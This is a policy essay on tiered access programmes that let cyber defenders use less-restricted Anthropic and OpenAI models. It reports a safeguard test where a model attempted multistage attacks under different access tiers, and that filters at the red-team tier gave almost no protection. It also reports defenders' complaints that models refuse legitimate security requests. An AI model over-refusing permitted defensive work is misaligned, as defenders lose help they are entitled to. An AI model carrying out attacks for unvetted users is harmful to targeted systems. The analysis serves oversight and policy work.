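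The October change was much larger, because individuals and ordinary businesses could now qualify for a Mythos model. Anthropic had said in June that it intended to do this for specific defensive tasks. It also published a test of the new safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, which it calls its most capable cyber model yet. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multistage attack.

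| Access | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

For Defense Access, this is useful evidence that the extra risk is limited. Four successes in 50 is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 19 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because five attempts at the same challenge are not independent. A determined attacker could also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 57 per cent. But monitoring should bring repeated blocks by the filter to a reviewer's attention.

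In the same test, the filters for Red Team Access provided no protection against the attacks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model completed 68 per cent of the trials at this tier and 67.6 per cent with no safeguards at all. Professional testers need the model to carry out simulated attacks, so this is not a fault, but almost all of the protection has to come from checking applicants and monitoring what they do. For the attacks in the test, wrongly admitting someone to this tier would be as serious as giving them an unrestricted model.

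Neither company's programme terms or expansion announcements give the number of applicants refused, the results of random audits or the number of members who have lost access. The membership totals are also vague. OpenAI announced growth to "thousands" of individuals in April, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the company still described participation as "thousands" in November. The public record shows that the written tiers have widened, mostly with stated reasons, but without these figures it is impossible to tell whether the criteria have also eroded in practice, with staff accepting weaker proof than they did at the start.

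### How broad should access be?

OpenAI argues for giving defensive tools to as many legitimate users as possible. In April it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants clear, objective criteria, with checks it can increasingly automate. The main benefit is fairness to small defenders. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may protect more people than a large company, but is unlikely to know anyone at OpenAI.

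Objective criteria also make favouritism harder and give refused applicants something definite to challenge. But automated checks are better at establishing identity than purpose. Broad, automated admission therefore suits Red less well than a tier like Blue, which adds little help with the most dangerous requests.

Anthropic prefers to widen access in stages. Its early partners could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models, and Anthropic could learn from a manageable group before admitting more people. The drawback is that other defenders have to wait. A company that chooses its first partners by the importance of their software will tend to choose large, established organisations.

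The two positions are closer in practice than in principle. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. OpenAI started GPT-6 Cyber with a small group, and its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards.

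*Asymmetry by Design* (Shaun Ee and co-authors, 2025) offers a framework that explains this overlap. It uses "differential access" to mean shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It proposes that developers promote wide access to low-risk capabilities and manage access to riskier ones, with different levels for different users. For the most dangerous capabilities, developers would deny access by default but still give priority to selected defenders, so that those defenders can prepare for when attackers have something similar.

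Under this framework, how widely a tier should be available depends on which capabilities it unlocks. Secure code review can be open to everyone, and both companies allow it on their general models. Malware analysis calls for managed access, as in Blue and Defense Access. Attacks on power grids belong in the last group, even if the applicant intends only to run tests. Someone still has to decide which group each capability belongs in, and that person will face pressure to classify it as less dangerous.

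Some defenders think the current limits are too strict. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models. Some researchers complained in November that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from downloadable models. These complaints are worth testing, for example by comparing what defenders can do under Blue with what the downloadable models can do. If the attackers' tools are better at the same work, Blue is wrongly refusing defenders' requests without much benefit.

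### The companies' own interests

OpenAI and Anthropic write the criteria, judge the applicants and sell the service. They earn revenue from customers they admit and may lose those they refuse to a competitor. Individuals need a paid plan to join either programme, and large security companies can build whole product lines on a model. Under OpenAI's terms, buying a contract does not guarantee access. This rule is useful, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI's staff apply it.

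OpenAI also subsidises access for some users. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, all of whom may be unprofitable customers. The company may still gain from the subsidies later, because people tend to keep using tools they have learned.

Both companies also have strong reasons to refuse dangerous applicants. If a member used one of their models to shut down a hospital, the company could face lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its other customers. Export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline in June, which showed the company how quickly a government can intervene. The incentive to avoid misuse should be stronger for these companies than for many gatekeepers, because monitoring makes it easier to trace an attack to a particular account.

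These two interests may not balance at the right level. The company suffers only part of the harm from an attack, and the hospital's patients suffer the rest. Revenue also arrives every month, while a serious incident may never happen or may be impossible to trace. Competition can make this worse if a refused firm can take the same weak evidence to a more lenient company. It may have a similar effect among vehicle-testing stations.

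Some of the earlier remedies would be simple to adopt here. The people who approve applications should not have sales targets, and an outside auditor could recheck a random sample of members. The companies could also tell each other when they have withdrawn a member's access for misuse, and give the accused firm a way to correct mistakes. They would need legal advice before sharing ordinary refusals, since competitors who jointly decide whom to serve may break competition law.

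### How long a restriction stays useful

A restricted model matters less when people can get a similar one elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most important alternatives because their developers publish the numerical parameters that make the model work. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without monitoring and retrain it to remove its refusals. Nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded.

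The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to the models in these programmes, open-weight equivalents would appear in the following periods.

| Restricted model | First limited release | Open-weight equivalent after 4–7 months |
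|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7, 2026 | September to December 2026 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 10, 2026 | December 2026 to March 2027 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5, 2026 | March to June 2027 |

These dates are only illustrations. The estimate covers two models at one point in time, and an unusually large advance could take longer to copy. Performance on test tasks may also differ from performance in a real attack. Anthropic's forecast in June was longer; it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That forecast covered companies in general, including those that keep their parameters secret.

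Even so, a head start of several months should change how a gatekeeper uses its time. A three-week review takes up about a sixth of a four-month head start and a tenth of a seven-month one. Anthropic gives qualifying organisations Defense Access while it considers them for Red Team Access, which reduces the time lost without lowering the standard for the riskier tier.

Defenders also have to use that time to repair the flaws they find. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Over the whole period, developers released more than 9,300 patches, Punto Informatico reports. The comparison is rough, because one patch can fix several flaws and the figures come from only some of the partners, but it suggests that repairs lag well behind discoveries. Admitting another thousand organisations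 that only find flaws might achieve less than helping those already admitted to fix them.

Membership lasts longer than a single model's head start. Anthropic gives approved members its current models "and new models moving forward", so someone wrongly admitted in October 2026 could still have access to a much more powerful model in 2028. The tier is therefore worth guarding for as long as new models stay ahead of what anyone can download, even though each model may need protection for less than a year. A yearly recheck would be too slow, because a member might already have used two or three new models by the time of the first one. It would be better to re-verify members when a more capable model is released.

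Older models should become easier to get as equivalent models become widely available. OpenAI's tiers partly follow this pattern, since Blue users get reduced refusals on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not on the newest GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, nearly nine months after its release. If open-weight models match it before then, tight restrictions in its last few weeks would do little except inconvenience approved users.

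A restriction can remain useful for a while after an open-weight equivalent appears. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, so a hosted model may still be easier for an unskilled attacker to use. A gatekeeper can respond by demanding less proof for access to the older model while continuing to monitor how people use it.

The gap could also become an excuse for opening models too early. In February OpenAI justified its pilot partly by predicting that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. That prediction supports giving defenders a head start, but not opening the same capability to unvetted people. The risk of opening a model falls once an equivalent actually exists, and a company that widens access months earlier gives attackers the capability months sooner. As with the H200 chip, the seller's release of something better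 is not enough to justify opening the older product.

The companies could avoid this by setting the condition for wider access before they release a model. An independent tester would give the restricted model and the best open-weight models the same cyber tasks every few months, with the safeguards removed from both. A company would widen access to a capability only when an open-weight model matched the restricted model on it, or when better safeguards or evidence about applicants justified the change on their own.
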